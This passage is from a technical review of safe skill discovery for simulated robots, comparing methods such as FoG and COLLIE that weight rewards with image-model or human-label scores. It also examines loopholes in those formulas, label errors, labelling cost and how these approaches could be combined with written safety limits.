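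FoG also steered the cheetah and a four-legged robot away from hazardous areas, which CLIP recognised by the colour of the ground. METRA did better with a hand-written score of 1 in safe areas and 0 in hazardous ones, but a hand-written reward performed poorly on the flipping task. These results suggest writing the limit by hand where a simple formula exists and using a pretrained model only where it doesn't.

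The experiments also exposed several problems:

- With ρ = 0, the four-legged robot rarely flipped but stayed near its starting point. Raising ρ to 0.1 eliminated the flips and let it explore much more.
- When Yang and colleagues combined two requirements, no flipping and no entry to one area, the cheetah met only the one about flipping.
- CLIP's scores were too noisy to serve as the whole reward. A robot trained on them alone learned only static postures.

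The second problem is serious for arms, since both arm studies impose at least five limits at once.

Yang and colleagues tried FoG on a simulated Franka arm in a kitchen, with descriptions such as "robotic arm is stretched". The arm's movements shifted towards different areas, but the researchers found no way to use the skills for kitchen tasks and did not measure violations. *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (2024), which uses a language model to restrict the range of skills, suggests that adding image models could improve understanding of the scene.

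### When undesirable states earn nothing

Multiplying the reward by zero removes the gain from an undesirable state but does not add a penalty. If the arm pushes a cube off the table, it keeps the reward for sliding the cube to the edge and loses only the reward it could have received afterwards.

Multiplying the reward by the score also creates a loophole. LSD's and METRA's rewards cancel over a round trip, but under FoG an arm could push the cube outwards in states that score 1 and drag it back in states that score 0. The return would then carry no penalty, and the arm could collect the outward reward again. Yang and colleagues do not report such behaviour, but the formula doesn't prevent it.

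Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLIE*, use a similar formula with a weight based on human labels. A person marks segments as bad (0), neutral (1) or good (2). The weight of a new state depends on its distance d_k, in the skill encoder's space, to the nearest labelled state of each kind:

$$w(s)=\frac{\sum_{k=0}^{2}k\,e^{-d_k}}{\sum_{k=0}^{2}e^{-d_k}}$$

A state that is equally far from all three kinds has a weight of 1, so the algorithm treats an unfamiliar danger as neutral until someone labels an example. COLLIE shortens that period by choosing unfamiliar segments for labelling. For most tasks, it needed only 40 labelled segments of 20 steps each. In one task, labels from real people worked as well as simulated ones.

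This table gives the share of visited areas that were safe for a simulated four-legged "ant":

| Task | METRA | COLLIE | Hand-made weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go north only | 20% | 97% | 93% |
| Stay within a range | 24% | 81% | 94% |
| Avoid holes | 75% | 91% | 99% |

The last column shows results for the hand-made weight, which contains no labelling errors. Even with that weight, 63% of the areas the robot visited in a room with scattered hazards were unsafe. Better judgement alone would therefore not be enough to prevent violations, since the reward does not limit them.

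Luan and colleagues also tried adding the weight to the reward instead of multiplying the reward by it, which gave worse results, especially in the task with holes. Their weight is never negative, so adding it rewards the robot for staying still in a good place. The test is therefore weak evidence about adding a real penalty, as SLIM does.

COLLIE assumes that successive states are about equally desirable. This assumption fits a robot walking towards a hole better than a cube at the edge of a table. Suppose the cube's last state on the table is neutral, the next one is bad, and they are one unit apart in the encoder's space. With no good examples nearby, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. COLLIE weights each step by the state it starts from, so the robot still receives about three quarters of the normal reward for the first step of the fall.

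### What a person or a camera can see on an arm

Feedback can only cover what the judge can perceive. For a simulated arm, a plausible division looks like this:

| Event | Person watching a video | Image model scoring one frame | Written limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cup lies on the floor | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| The arm tips a full cup over a laptop | Yes | Probably | Only if someone foresaw it |
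| The hand moves at 2.5 m/s | Roughly | No | Yes |
| The hand presses on a rigid box with 120 N instead of 20 N | No | No | Yes |
| A wrist joint is 3° from its stop | Hardly | Hardly | Yes |

The two presses on the box produce nearly the same image because rigid bodies in a simulator do not visibly bend. Small changes in joint angle are also hard to see. FoG's images are 64 pixels wide, so if one covers 1.3 m of the scene, each pixel covers about 2 cm. If the fingertips are 15 cm from the wrist, turning the wrist through its whole 8.5° safety margin moves them 2.2 cm, or about one pixel.

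To save computing time, FoG can score one frame and reuse the result for the next few. Longer gaps led to more flips, although gaps of 10 and 20 frames did about equally well, probably because a flip lasts a long time. A hard impact is brief and could easily fall between two scored frames.

Displaying contact forces and joint angles beside the video would help a person judge a skill, but the learned reward needs the same information. A reward network that receives only the Panda scene's 42 numbers, which leave out contact force, could not reliably learn to penalize pressing too hard, even from careful human judgments. Once the simulator provides the force, writing a limit on it is simpler than learning one from feedback.

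### Errors, cost and the missing bound

People and models make mistakes when they judge behaviour. In simulations by Hussonnois and colleagues, a labeller who was wrong 10% of the time had only a modest effect on SRSD, but one who was wrong 50% of the time made the skills much worse before further training. When the researchers labelled 400 segments themselves, they disagreed with the simulated labeller on 30%, partly because they accepted paths that ended just outside a target. Accepting a near miss is harmless when a robot is walking to a target, but not when it is putting a box on a table, because a box placed just over the edge will fall.

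Luan and colleagues tested errors of this kind by assigning random labels near the boundaries of unsafe areas. In one task, the score for safe exploration fell by 19% at the highest error level, while in another it hardly changed. Neither result covers systematic errors, such as when a model never recognises a spill.

The 400 labels took about 20 minutes, again using drawings of paths. Judging an arm would take longer because the person would have to watch each movement. If every segment had 50 steps, 400 labels would cover 20,000 steps, or 0.4% of the 4.8 million steps in one set of full episodes across AMBIDEX's 16,000 scenes. Rare accidents would often be missed. If one segment in 1,000 contains a particular accident, there is a 67% chance that none of 400 random segments contains it.

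HaSD, SRSD and FoG have no equivalent of SASD's limit ε. Their scores rank or classify behaviour, and training trades those scores off against diversity. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a pretrained model is not guaranteed to give appropriate scores, and that scoring single states may miss problems in how a movement unfolds.

Testing the finished skills with the same judge does not fill this gap. After 300 independent episodes without a violation, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the violation rate. If the judge misses 30% of unsafe episodes, the bound rises to about 1.4%. If the judge cannot detect force at all, no number of clean episodes can bound how often the robot uses excessive force.

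### Combining judgement with written limits

Human feedback can supplement written limits. A simulator can check forces, speeds and joint angles at every physics step, while people look for kinds of damage that the limits don't cover. SLIM could support this with an extra critic for the learned reward. FoG could multiply only the discovery reward by its score, leaving a separate safety penalty at full strength.

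Engineers could also turn people's objections into written limits. If a labeller notices the arm tipping a cup, an engineer can add a limit on the cup's tilt, perhaps starting from a program drafted by a language model. The engineer could then replay logged episodes to check whether the limit flags the accident but not ordinary pouring. After that, the simulator could check every episode against the limit, freeing the labeller to review other behaviour.

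None of these papers tests such a combination on an arm. FoG's failure with two requirements is a reason for caution, because each added objective can restrict exploration further. A useful experiment would leave one known danger, such as tipping a cup, off the written list. It would measure how many labels people must provide before the arm stops doing it, and whether violations of the written limits rise in the meantime.
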